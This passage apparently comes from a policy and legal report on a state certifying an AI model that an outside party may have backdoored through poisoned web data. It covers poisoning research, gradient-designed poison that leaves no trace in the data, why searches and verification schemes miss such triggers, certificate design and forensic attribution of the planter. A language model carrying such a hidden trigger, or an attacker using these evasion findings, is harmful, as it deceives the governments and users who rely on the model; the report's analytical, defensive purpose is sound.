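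Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves nearly the opposite for an attacker who can only supply poisoned examples. Such an attacker cannot teach a model to recognise a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn from the same number of examples, each marked as containing the trigger or not. If training on those examples teaches one model to recognise the trigger, anyone else with as many marked examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises it too.

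Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with the proof. When a secret rule depended on one number in a list of 16, the poisoned models learned to apply it with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders with the same number of marked examples reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule depended on all 16 numbers, neither the models nor the defenders did better than chance.

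Even so, the company may be unable to find X's backdoor. Kaneko makes clear that the proof is about reconstructing a trigger rule from examples marked as containing the trigger, not about discovering that a backdoor exists, and the company has no such examples. In one experiment the defender found its own examples by searching the model. The search worked well for simple triggers but mostly failed when ten separate strings had to appear together, even though it started from the backdoor's exact output, which the company would not know either. The company therefore cannot rely on any existing method to find X's backdoor, although no theorem shows that finding it is impossible.

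### When the trigger is not in the data

Kaneko's proof also leaves out poison that an attacker has optimised by computer to have a particular effect. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt with such poison, although neither the prompt nor the response appeared anywhere in the training data. They used gradients to design other text that would push the models towards this behaviour during training. They had to poison less than 0.005% of the tokens, and the models' scores on standard language tests did not suffer. The models were pretrained from scratch, so the result bears directly on X's kind of attack.

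Bouaziz and colleagues present this as a way for the owner of a dataset to prove that a model was trained on it. The owner asks the model the secret question, which a model not trained on the dataset would almost never answer correctly by chance (p < 10⁻⁵⁵). An attacker could use the same technique to hide a trigger. Even if the company already knew the trigger, it could search its whole corpus and find nothing, and Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner would have no memorised copy to extract from the model.

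The technique has limits as a weapon. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.005% is 5 million tokens, about 12 times as much as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. The attacker presumably also needs a model similar enough to the target to design the text against. And getting a model to give a fixed answer to a fixed question falls far short of getting it to sabotage code for B's ministries. If X could overcome these obstacles, though, even a developer that had kept and searched every document might have no realistic way of finding the trigger.

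## What a state can honestly certify about a model that may be poisoned

State A's certificate was false, though A signed it in good faith. A could have avoided this by making a weaker claim, but the certificate might then have been of little use to State B. How much A can honestly certify depends on what good faith requires, what A can find out and how much of that B can check.

### What good faith requires

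Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, the main treaty on how treaties work, provides that every treaty in force binds its parties and "must be performed by them in good faith". The Convention does not define "good faith". Lawyers generally take it to mean that a state must carry out its obligations honestly and with regard to their purpose, without exploiting the wording to escape them.

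Article 26 would apply directly only if A issued its certificate under a treaty with B. B also has reason to want a treaty because Article 27 bars a state from using its domestic law as an excuse for failing to perform one. If A has agreed in the treaty to show B's inspectors the company's training records, it cannot later refuse on the grounds that its trade-secret law protects them.

Sincerity, accuracy and care are separate. A is sincere if it believes what it certifies, accurate if what it certifies is true, and careful if it made a reasonable effort to find out. In the running example, A was sincere and careful but inaccurate. If A had tested nothing and the model had happened to be clean, A would have been sincere and accurate but careless.

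Good faith plainly requires sincerity, and it can't require accuracy, because a state can be honestly mistaken. Care is less clear. An official who avoids asking the company about a strange test result, in order to be able to sign, is hardly acting honestly. Short of such deliberate ignorance, the words "good faith" do not settle how hard A must look, so the treaty should. (The legal effect of a false certificate is a separate matter.)

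### Three certificates

State A could certify that the model has no hidden behaviour of the kinds on B's list, that A knows of no such behaviour, or that the company took certain precautions and made certain searches. The table applies each of these statements to the model that Party X has poisoned.

| Certificate | True or false? | What B can check |
|---|---|---|
| Absence: the model has none of the listed behaviours | False | B could disprove it by finding the backdoor, but cannot confirm it |
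| Knowledge: A knows of none | True, but A could sign it without having looked | A little, through interviews, internal documents and whistleblowers |
| Process: the company took these precautions and made these searches, with these results | True, if the company did the work | Most of it, by examining records and repeating tests |

B wants the absence certificate, but A should not sign it. A knowledge certificate is honest, but it is unclear whose knowledge counts. The ministry that signs knows only what others tell it. An engineer may have noticed something odd and not reported it, or A's intelligence service may have detected X's campaign and kept it secret. The certificate would then correctly describe what the ministry knows but not what the state knows. A should therefore name the bodies it asked, including the company and A's intelligence services.

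Much of what a process certificate could cover comes from Banerjee and Aarne. They recommend that developers record the web address and date of each pretraining document, note which model wrote each synthetic example, log every filter and change applied to the data, and keep the data in storage that nobody can alter unnoticed. B's inspectors could check all of this, but none of it would have kept X out, because X's pages had real addresses and dates, and secure storage preserves poisoned data along with the rest. The records would mainly be useful after the poisoning was discovered.

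A process certificate can also include measurements. Suppose B's list includes running a hidden command, and the company gives the model 3,000 tasks that mention B's ministries, with one attempt at each. If the model never runs the command, the company can say with 95% confidence that the model would run it on less than about 0.1% of similar tasks (three divided by the number of tests). B can repeat the test. However, the result provides no evidence about triggers that were not in the tasks.

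### The argument against certifying

The argument against certification is that a state cannot rule out a behaviour that an outsider has planted in a model. An honest certificate can claim only what the state can know, so it is weak evidence about planted behaviours. The state could make it sound stronger only by claiming more than it knows.

The first step is well supported. As the previous section showed, A's company cannot rely on any existing method to find X's backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne add that they know of no technique for detecting certain kinds of poisoning. One is "phantom transfer", in which the poisoned data gets past even a defender who knows exactly what the attacker is trying to achieve.

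Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make a similar argument about testing in general in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. A model that conceals a property during an evaluation gives answers that look the same as those of a model without it, so good results cannot establish that the property is absent. Their main concern is models that behave differently because they recognise a test. A backdoored model's answers also look the same as a clean model's whenever the trigger is missing, whether or not the model recognises the test.

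The second step follows from the earlier calculation of how much a clean pass lowers the chance of a backdoor. If A is honest, its signature lowers that chance only as far as A's search could have detected a backdoor, and if A didn't search, B has learned nothing about X. A backdoor that A planted itself is different, because an honest A wouldn't sign a certificate it knew was false. A signature from a government that B trusts is therefore excellent evidence that this government didn't sabotage the model, but poor evidence that nobody else did.

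The argument rules out certifying that a model has no backdoor, but it doesn't rule out every certificate, because searches do detect some backdoors. Seth and Sankarapu themselves accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrow, well-specified properties. If the trigger is "work for B's government", the company can test for it directly, and a clean result is useful.

### Three replies

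One reply is that a process certificate is still informative, because B can see from the list of searches which attacks the company would probably have caught, and can compare suppliers. But B should not take the list on trust. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that test results reported by the developer provide very little confidence on their own.

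People may also read too much into a process certificate. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A process certificate that B can check is not fragile, but it becomes so when a minister in B announces that the model is "certified free of backdoors".

A better reply is that A and B can search together. B knows the names of its own ministries, programs and file paths, and X may well have chosen the trigger from among them. B can add these names, which A's company cannot guess, to the tests. This would raise the detection rate for the backdoors B has most reason to fear.

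B may not want to give A a list of its internal software, and the company will not want to give B the model. Scher and Thiergart describe a possible solution, a trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. B's test questions and the model's weights would go in, and only the results would come out. They warned in 2024 that existing chips might not be secure enough against a determined state. Until they are, inspectors could run the tests in a data centre that both governments trust.

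The two governments could also pool what their intelligence services know about poisoning campaigns. A draft treaty between the United States and China, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have each side run its own verification, supported by declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. The paper notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has benefited from intelligence supplied by states, as with Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment.

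B can also protect itself without relying on A. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a government buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work. This protects well against one compromised company, but less well against X, because X's text is on the public web and every developer's crawler may have collected it.

Finally, a certificate can contain promises as well as statements of fact. A can promise to warn B if it finds a backdoor, and then to repair the model, without knowing whether the model has one. Such a promise could be more useful to B than anything A can state about the model today. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, set in 2028, the company discovers after nine months that its coding agent is compromised, and every system updated in that time becomes suspect. If A warned B promptly, B could stop using the model and start rechecking its code, provided B had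 kept records of which code the model wrote.

A might break its promise to warn B. Its intelligence service could learn of the backdoor and exploit it against B instead of reporting it. But once someone in A knows about the backdoor and A has not told B, there is again a secret that whistleblowers, interviews or B's spies could reveal. A duty to warn is therefore easier to police than a statement that no backdoor exists.

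### What the verification proposals would establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is one of several published schemes for checking whether states comply with agreements about AI. It divides the work into four tasks. Inspectors must check that a state has accurately declared how it used its AI chips, that the declared models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires, that declared data centres are not used for anything undeclared, and that there are no hidden data centres.

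Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features built into chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

In the running case, the company declares its training run accurately, including the documents that X wrote. It has no secret data centre and does no secret training. The taps and sensors record exactly the computation it declared, and its staff answer every question truthfully. B could therefore complete three of the four tasks and find nothing wrong. Only the fourth, checking the properties of the data and the model, could expose the backdoor, and only if B has a test that detects it. Baker and colleagues concentrate on how to run tests without leaking secrets,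 and leave the design of better tests to others.

The scheme's designers also meant it to catch violations that use thousands of chips for months. They say it would cover a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about 100%. X's documents might make up less than 0.001% of that data.

Baker and colleagues recognise that malicious data can create backdoors. Among other checks, they suggest that a developer trace a random sample of its data to a legitimate origin. The sample would almost certainly miss X's documents, and any it included would pass, because they did come from the public web. In a footnote, they concede that whoever wrote the scraped content may have tampered with it. They suggest using only public datasets old enough to make such an attack impractically slow, but this would somewhat reduce the model's performance, and X could still get through by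 planting the documents early enough.

Other proposals have the same gap. Scher and Thiergart distinguish between making an evaluation authentic, so that the right model is tested under the agreed conditions, and making it effective, so that the test measures what it should. They regard the first problem as nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations and the second as a long scientific project. X's backdoor is a problem of effectiveness. Scher and Thiergart also mention re-running parts of the training and inspecting the records for "obvious backdooring", but as checks on a developer who is trying to cheat.

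In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) examine how to detect unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres, assuming that somebody is trying to hide them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) covers traffic into and out of data centres but expressly does not address whether the declared work complies with the rules.

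These schemes are designed to address cheating by a state, so they shouldn't be judged failures for missing an outsider. They could stop state A from lying about its process, testing one model and delivering another, or adding a backdoor in a secret training run. That would make a process certificate much more believable.

### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) explores ways for a developer to prove that a particular dataset produced a particular model. The developer gives the verifier the data, the training code and checkpoints saved during training. The verifier then makes three main checks.

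The first concerns the random seed, the number from which the software derives the model's starting weights and the order of the data. The developer must calculate it from the data itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r),

where d₁ to dₐ are the items of data, r is a short random number that the developer chooses, ∘ means joining end to end, and H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short number that changes unpredictably if the input changes at all. If the developer later altered one character of the data, the seed would give a completely different order, which would not match the checkpoints.

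The verifier also tests for memorisation. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, so each checkpoint should do better on the data that the developer says it was trained on most recently. Finally, the verifier retrains a few segments and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints. Excluding this retraining, the new tests can take as little as 1.3% of the computing used for the original training.

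Choi and colleagues worked mostly with a model of 124 million weights. They acknowledge that any check that uses much less computation than the original training will almost certainly miss a declaration of training data that is wrong about only a few items. Their method therefore cannot yet detect an inserted backdoor. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own training data and nobody can specify that data in advance.

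*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) greatly reduces the first of these limits. Its software records a fingerprint of the weights and data at every training step, then replays a random 1% of the steps to check whether the declared data gives the recorded result. On models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, it was nearly certain to detect undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. It slowed training of the 2-billion-weight model by at most 19%.

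If a dishonest company slipped 250 undeclared documents into 250 different training steps, replaying 1% of steps would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰) of including at least one of those steps. With 500 steps, the chance would be over 99%. These odds depend on the poison being spread out, as it was in Liu and Sharma's attacks. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Pythia with just four batches made up entirely of poison, and replaying 1% of steps would hit at least one of those only about 4% of the time. B should ask for more steps to be replayed if it suspects the company itself.

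None of this helps against X, because the company declared X's documents along with everything else and trained on them exactly as it said. The proof would correctly confirm that the company trained on the declared data, including the poisoned documents, but it wouldn't show that the data was harmless.

Liu and Sharma's method would still be useful later, because it lets a verifier check whether a given text was used in training. If B found one of X's documents on the web, it could check whether A's model had trained on it. If A then retrained the model without X's documents, B could confirm that they had been removed, which would help it enforce a promise to repair the model.

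### Opening the corpus or keeping it secret

B's experts would search better if they could see the training data. Seth and Sankarapu cite a blind game in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. The teams with tools for examining the model's internals did clearly better than a team without access to the data. This was only one game, and researchers had planted the objective, but the result fits common sense.

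The company has good reasons to refuse. Its data is valuable and may include personal information, and openness can also help attackers. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters secret, because it is harder to write poison that passes a filter the attacker hasn't seen. An inspector who studied A's filters on B's behalf would then know how to get past them.

B can judge a filter without seeing how it works. Banerjee and Aarne recommend feeding known malicious samples to filters to check that nobody has tampered with the filters. B's experts could measure a filter's quality the same way, by supplying their own malicious samples and counting how many get through. The company would have to keep those samples out of the real training set.

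Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer hand over only hashes of the data and supply the full data on an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a similar proposal for a neutral cluster. B's experts could run their searches on such a cluster and take away only the results.

The company can also give B a hash of the whole corpus before training starts, which cryptographers call a commitment. It cannot then remove embarrassing documents after a discovery, or add forged ones to make X look guilty, without B noticing. If the company hashes each document separately and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, it can later show B a single document and prove that it belonged to the corpus without revealing the rest.

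A commitment to a hash of the corpus doesn't prove that the corpus is clean, because a poisoned corpus can be hashed like any other. It also doesn't clear A, which could have posted the poison on the web before the company's crawler collected it. Nor can hashes be used to find variants of X's document, since moving one comma changes the hash. The company must therefore keep the corpus as well as the hash, and let somebody search it.

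In principle, B could search the training data without seeing it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that the weights came from that data. Auditors can later request the result of a calculation on the committed data and weights, which stay hidden. B might ask how many documents mention one of its ministries together with programming instructions.

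Liu and Sharma consider cryptographic proofs of this kind usually too slow to be practical, and cite one that takes up to a second per training step for a model with only 10 million weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights as the natural starting point. Proofs limited to such fine-tuning would not cover pretraining, where X's documents are.

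### What existing rules ask

Existing rules mostly require precautions, which is sensible given what developers can know. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their behaviour. This includes, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. A provider can take these measures and still have a poisoned model. Article 55, which applies to the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks, requires adversarial testing and adequate cybersecurity but does not mention data poisoning.

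In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, with partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, issued guidance on AI data security. They advise organisations to track where data comes from, verify it with hashes and digitally sign approved changes. They also recommend that buyers ask suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free of *known* compromised data. This is close to a knowledge certificate, and an honest supplier could give it even for the model X has poisoned, because the supplier doesn't know about the poisoning. Unlike the AI Act, the guidance is not legally binding.

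Seth and Sankarapu compare seven laws and frameworks from around the world, including Article 55 and California's SB-53. They find that none gives independent evaluators enough access to check everything the rules presuppose. A provider may be able to comply through its own documents and internal reviews. B would therefore learn little from a certificate in which A confirmed only that the company had obeyed the law.

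### A certificate that A could defend

State A could combine a process certificate with a limited statement of knowledge and promises about the future. In the running case, the combined certificate might contain the following.

| Element | What A would put in the certificate |
|---|---|
| Scope | The hash of the exact model file, the listed behaviours, and the kinds of trigger that the company and B tested |
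| Method | The data sources, filters and searches, the number of attempts in each test, the results, and which of them B repeated |
| Knowledge | That the company, the signing ministry and A's intelligence services know of no listed behaviour |
| Date | The day the searches ended, and a day on which the certificate expires |
| Residual doubt | The kinds of backdoor that the searches would probably miss |
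| Duty to notify | A deadline for warning B of any suspected backdoor, whoever in A discovers it |
| Duty to retest | New searches after any further training, or when a better method appears |

The entry on residual doubt should give B something specific to act on, such as "we did not test for triggers based on the names of B's internal software". "No test is perfect" is too general to help B, because it would be true of any model.

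A could try to measure how often the developer detects backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises in which security companies try to poison leading models, and A and B could arrange one on copies of this model. If outsiders planted 20 backdoors and the developer found 14, its detection rate would be 70%, but with so few trials the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 88%. X might also have used a method that none of the outsiders thought of. A should report the result as a score in that exercise, not as the probability that the model is clean.

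The expiry date matters because search methods improve. Under a duty to retest, the company would have to run any important new tool, such as the Microsoft researchers' scanner, even if the model had not changed. A would then have to send B the result.

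## How a planted behaviour could be traced to its source

Suppose State A keeps its promise to retest the model, and a new tool finds the backdoor. A warns State B and adds that an outsider must have planted it. B wants to know whether that is true. Tracing means finding out who planted a behaviour. Whether the law treats the planting as the act of a state is a separate question that can wait until there is a suspect.

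### Four explanations

The behaviour may have been planted by a foreign state, a private party, someone inside the company, or A itself, which now blames an outsider. Investigators would expect different evidence in each case.

| Who planted it | On the public web | In the company's records | In other developers' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign state | Poisoned documents older than the training run, many of which never reached the training set | An ordinary path through the crawler and filters | Possibly the same backdoor |
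| Private party | The same, perhaps with less effort to hide the author | The same | The same |
| Insider | Probably nothing | Examples with no outside source, or changes made by one person | Nothing |
| State A | Nothing, or documents that A posted as cover | Gaps, or documents that skipped a filter or appear unusually often | Nothing, unless A posted enough to affect them |

Technical evidence therefore distinguishes an outsider from someone inside A much better than it distinguishes a government from a private group. The trigger may help a little. Anyone could choose the name of B's health ministry, but if the trigger is a file path found only on that ministry's machines, the planter had information about B that few people have, which suggests an intelligence service (possibly A's) or a leak.

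### Finding the documents

Investigators first need to find the training documents that taught the model the behaviour. If they know the trigger and the company has kept its corpus, they can start with a text search. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that matches a model's output word for word against trillions of tokens of training text. The tool would work well if the model repeated Party X's documents exactly, but X could have used a language model to word each one differently. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did far worse than a rival tool at finding the source of code passages longer than 15 tokens once the names in the code had been changed.

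Data attribution looks for documents that moved the model's weights in the relevant direction, whatever their wording. The best-known method, the influence function, estimates how an output would change if one document had been missing from training:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here z is the training document and z′ the suspicious output. The gradient, ∇L, measures how the model's error on a text changes as each weight changes. H⁻¹ corrects for how sharply the training error curves in different directions. A document scores high if learning it would move the weights in much the same way as learning the suspicious output. H is far too large to calculate for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

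Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied such a method to a model with 8 billion weights and its entire training corpus of 160 billion tokens. The method was the best of those they compared at finding passages that affected the model's factual answers, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the facts. They did not test the method on poisoned data.

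In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions pick out the right text. They removed every sentence with a certain property from a training set and trained a second model on the rest to confirm that it no longer learned the property. They then looked at the ten sentences that each method ranked highest in the first model. With the best method, 86% of those sentences had the property for one grammatical construction but only 30% for another, for which keyword search scored 100%. The figure was 26% for facts learned from Wikipedia, where most of the other sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France.

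In B's investigation, the equivalent error would be accusing the author of a harmless page that mentions one of B's ministries. Sindlinger and colleagues warn of "unwarranted blame". Their models were small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, so accuracy could be better or worse on a commercial model.

### Tracing poison in particular

In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) presented what they believe was the first method for tracing a neural network's bad output back to poisoned training examples. The method sorts the training examples into two groups according to their effect on the weights, then makes a copy of the model unlearn one group. If the copy is at least as confident in the bad output as before, the method discards that group as clean. It repeats the process on the remaining examples until only the poison is left. Across attacks on image classifiers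 and a malware detector, at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poison.

These attacks were much easier to trace than X's would be. In the three backdoor attacks on image classifiers, poison made up 10% of the training data by default, compared with 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned. The largest of the classifiers' training sets had 2.6 million images.

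Shan and colleagues' method also did badly on models that complete programmers' code. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) found that it missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files, while their own tool, CodeTracer, missed at most 3%. CodeTracer uses a language model to describe the unsafe logic in the bad code, retrieves the 500 most similar training files, and has the language model judge each one. Gao and colleagues usually hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, and report that the tool still worked with 8 million.

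In one test, the method wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, or 0.05%. But there were only 20 poisoned files to find, so about two thirds of the files it flagged were clean. That is acceptable for a company cleaning its data, which can delete all 60, but it is a poor basis for accusing anyone.

CodeTracer also relies on the poison resembling the bad output. Hu and colleagues planted their most effective backdoor with prose that merely stated a rule, so investigators would have to look for descriptions of the behaviour as well as examples of it. Gradients may help. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had trained on insecure code and then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. It compared the gradients of training examples with those of the harmful answers. An insecure example scored higher than a secure one 60.4% of the time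 in one model and 86.5% in another, compared with 50% for guessing.

The method can process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end chips. At that speed, a corpus of 155 million documents would take about a week, although a larger model or longer documents would slow it down. Accuracy is the bigger obstacle. Even at 86.5% accuracy, about 21 million clean documents would rank above the average poisoned one. Random web pages might be easier to rule out than the closely matched secure code in this experiment, but they would have to be far easier for the ranking to be useful at this scale.

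*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports nearly perfect results with another method, on 5,000 fine-tuning examples of which 250 were poisoned. The most accurate results on poisoned language models thus come from fine-tuning, and it is uncertain whether any of these methods would find a few hundred poisoned documents in a web-scale corpus. They might find nothing if X used the technique of Bouaziz and colleagues, which keeps both the trigger and the response out of the training data. All these methods also need the training data, and *ToxScreen* notes that attackers might have deleted the poisoned part.

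A list of suspect documents is only a hypothesis about the cause. Investigators could test it by training two smaller models, one with the documents and one without. If only the first learns the backdoor, the documents can cause it. If neither does, the test proves less, because a small model might not learn what the large one did.

### From documents to people

Next, the investigators need to know when each document appeared. A date printed on a page proves nothing, because the page's owner can change it. A copy in an independent web archive is better evidence, but it shows only that the page existed by the day it was archived, and the page may have been online for months before then. If the company's records contain a page that no archive captured until after the training run, the investigators should ask whether somebody created it later to support a claim. The age of a domain name proves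 little about the author, because X could have bought an expired one.

Finding out who wrote the poisoned data is harder. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) trace poison to the participants responsible, but they do so in federated learning, where a known group trains a shared model together. The web has no list of participants, and some sites accept comments from people without an account.

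Governments have experience tracing hackers. According to *Attribution*, a survey by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, France's list of useful clues includes the attackers' servers, their methods and the chronology of their activities. For poisoned web pages, investigators could compare domain registrations, payments, hosting and posting times. But unlike a hacker, who has to connect to the victim's network and may appear in its logs, X never has to connect to the company. By the time anyone finds the backdoor, the websites where X posted may have deleted their logs.

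X may still have left evidence by testing the poison, because an outsider who wants to know whether it worked has to try the trigger on the finished model. If the company runs the model on its own servers and keeps records of requests, it can search them for anyone who used the trigger before it was discovered. This would work best if the trigger is a rare string, and hardly at all if it is a subject that B's own staff mention every day. If X could download the weights, it could test the model in private, and the company would have no record of the test.

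Hershkovitz calls forensic attribution "immature and costly" and lists it as a research gap. That description seems fair, especially for tracing a document to its author.

### Two ways to be misled

As described earlier, A could have posted the documents on the public web itself, so that the company's records would support its excuse. (Conti remarks that a target of poisoning may try to shift the blame.)

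The number of failed comments could help identify the source. Only about 4% of the comments in Graf and colleagues' tests survived extraction and filtering, so an outsider who did not know the filters would leave about 24 failed comments for each success. If investigators found 300 poisoned comments on the web and 250 of them in the corpus, the author was either extraordinarily lucky or knew the filters. This would point towards A or an insider, though X might have learned about the filters from someone at the company. A careful government could also post thousands of useless comments to look like an outsider who did not know the filters.

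X may also imitate someone else. It could rent servers in a third country, write in that country's language and post during its office hours. If X wants A and B to quarrel, it could imitate A's intelligence service. Clues that are easy to copy should count for little. Suppose posts during State Y's office hours are 80% likely if Y did it and 60% likely if somebody else did. With even starting odds, this clue raises the probability that Y did it from 50% to only 57%. A payment record or a human source would be stronger evidence because it is harder to fake.

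Gao and colleagues admit that an attacker could mislead CodeTracer with a false report of bad behaviour, and suggest that a person review each report. B and A should also reproduce the behaviour on the exact model file named in the certificate before they try to trace it.

### A worked example

B could combine such clues using Bayes's rule. B takes the odds of one explanation against another and multiplies them by how likely the evidence is under the first, divided by how likely it is under the second. Suppose for now that only an outsider or A could be responsible, and that B initially considers them equally likely. The numbers are illustrative.

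Investigators find public documents that predate training. They would very probably find these if an outsider planted the backdoor (0.9), but A might also have posted some as cover (0.5). Investigators then find the same backdoor in other countries' models trained on the same crawl. This is fairly likely if an outsider poisoned the web (0.6), and less likely if A put most of the poison directly into its own company's data and posted only a little for show (0.2).

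| Evidence | Likelihood if an outsider did it | Likelihood if A did it | Odds for an outsider | Probability of an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Public documents predate training | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| Same backdoor in other countries' models | 0.6 | 0.2 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |

The evidence from other countries' models supports A's case more strongly than the documents do, because A would find it harder to arrange. If those models had been clean, the likelihoods would have been 0.4 and 0.8, and the probability that an outsider was responsible would have fallen to 47%.

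The result depends on some debatable assumptions. If B distrusted A from the start and gave the outsider only a 20% chance, the same evidence would raise it to 57%. The figure of 0.2 also assumes that A posted only a little of its poison on the public web. If A had posted all of it there, other models would be as likely to learn the backdoor as if an outsider had done it. The last clue would then be worthless, and the probability would stay at 64%. B would also have to allow for an insider, which would lower the figure further. The 84% is the probability that some outsider did it, so the case against X in particular is weaker.

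### How sure a state must be

*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), by a group of Chinese and European lawyers, lists four standards of proof that scholars have observed in international disputes. The weakest is prima facie evidence, which is enough unless someone rebuts it. The others, in ascending order, are preponderance of evidence, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts do not attach percentages to these standards, but 84% would surely satisfy a preponderance test and would fall short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

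No single standard of proof applies to cyber operations. According to Chen and colleagues, the prevailing view is that a state needs stronger evidence for a more severe response. B could reasonably stop using the model on mere suspicion, but it should have much stronger evidence before retaliating. CCDCOE quotes Estonia as asking for what is reasonable, not absolute certainty, and Brazil as insisting that technical difficulty does not justify a lower standard. It also notes that a state that takes countermeasures (otherwise unlawful acts in response to another state's unlawful act) against the wrong state is itself acting unlawfully, even if its mistake was reasonable.

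B need not publish its evidence. It might be tempted to get that evidence by hacking A's company and copying the corpus. Among Chen and colleagues, the Chinese lawyers think a state should not base a public accusation on unlawfully obtained evidence, while the Europeans think it may, though it must answer for the hacking.

### The uranium particles in Iran

International inspectors once had to assess a similar excuse. In June 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency told Iran that samples from its enrichment site at Natanz contained particles of highly enriched uranium, which was not in Iran's declared inventory (IAEA, 2003). Iran said the particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts.

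The agency could test this explanation by comparing the particles with uranium on equipment from the same suppliers. In August 2004 the Los Angeles Times' *Findings Back Tehran's Denials on Uranium* reported that, according to diplomats, at least some of the particles came from Pakistan but hundreds of other samples were still unexplained. Dawn reported that Pakistan sent centrifuge parts to Vienna for comparison in May 2005. Nuclear Engineering International, citing the Washington Post, reported that scientists from five countries, including the United States and Russia, had matched the parts to the Iranian samples.

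The IAEA's own conclusion was more cautious. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006) found that the results "tend, on balance, to support Iran's statement" about most of the highly enriched particles. The agency had not established where the rest came from, or where any of the low-enriched particles did. Inspectors also sampled a site in another country where, according to Iran, the suppliers had stored the parts. They found no trace of nuclear material, which the agency thought might be because the site had been renovated.

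Iran later used this explanation again. Arms Control Wonk (2012) recounts that Iran bulldozed a site called Lavisan-Shian before inspectors could visit. When inspectors later found enriched particles on equipment once stored there, Iran said that the supplier had contaminated it. If A reports a second backdoor, B should remember that A's explanation may be false this time, even if it was largely true before.

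The comparison with a poisoned model fails in several ways. Enrichment leaves uranium with a particular mix of isotopes, which is hard to fake, whereas anyone can copy a text or imitate its style. Iran could say where its parts came from, and Pakistan supplied equipment for comparison, but A does not know who X is, and X will not hand over its drafts. Most importantly, a match with Pakistani equipment was good evidence that Iran had not enriched those particles itself. A match between A's training data and a public web page is much weaker evidence that A did not plant the behaviour, because A could have written the page.

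### What A would have to open

Since the comparison could not explain every particle, the agency wanted the history of Iran's centrifuge work. Its governing board asked for access to people, purchasing records and some military-owned workshops, beyond what Iran's agreements formally required. Iran let inspectors read a one-page document about a supplier's 1987 offer but refused them a copy.

A would face similar demands. To show that X's documents entered the model in the ordinary way, the company would have to reveal its corpus, its filters, the documents those filters rejected and how many times it trained on each document it kept. It would also have to show who could change the data, to rule out an insider. A neutral computing cluster of the kind described earlier would protect some of these secrets, but B's experts would still learn a good deal.

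A has no general legal duty to prove its innocence. Chen and colleagues reject the idea that the burden of proof shifts to the state whose infrastructure an attack came from. But B will draw its own conclusions if A refuses to open its records. Suppose an innocent A would open them 60% of the time and a guilty A only 20%. If A opened them and B found nothing suspicious, the 84% probability of A's innocence in the example would rise to 94%. If A refused, it would fall to 73%, even though A might only be protecting trade secrets.

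The company's records also cannot show what A's intelligence service did without telling the company. If its officers posted the documents from ordinary accounts, the crawler logs would look the same as if X had posted them. To rule this out, B would need to see the service's own files, and A would probably refuse whether or not it was guilty.

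## When the state whose model was poisoned is responsible

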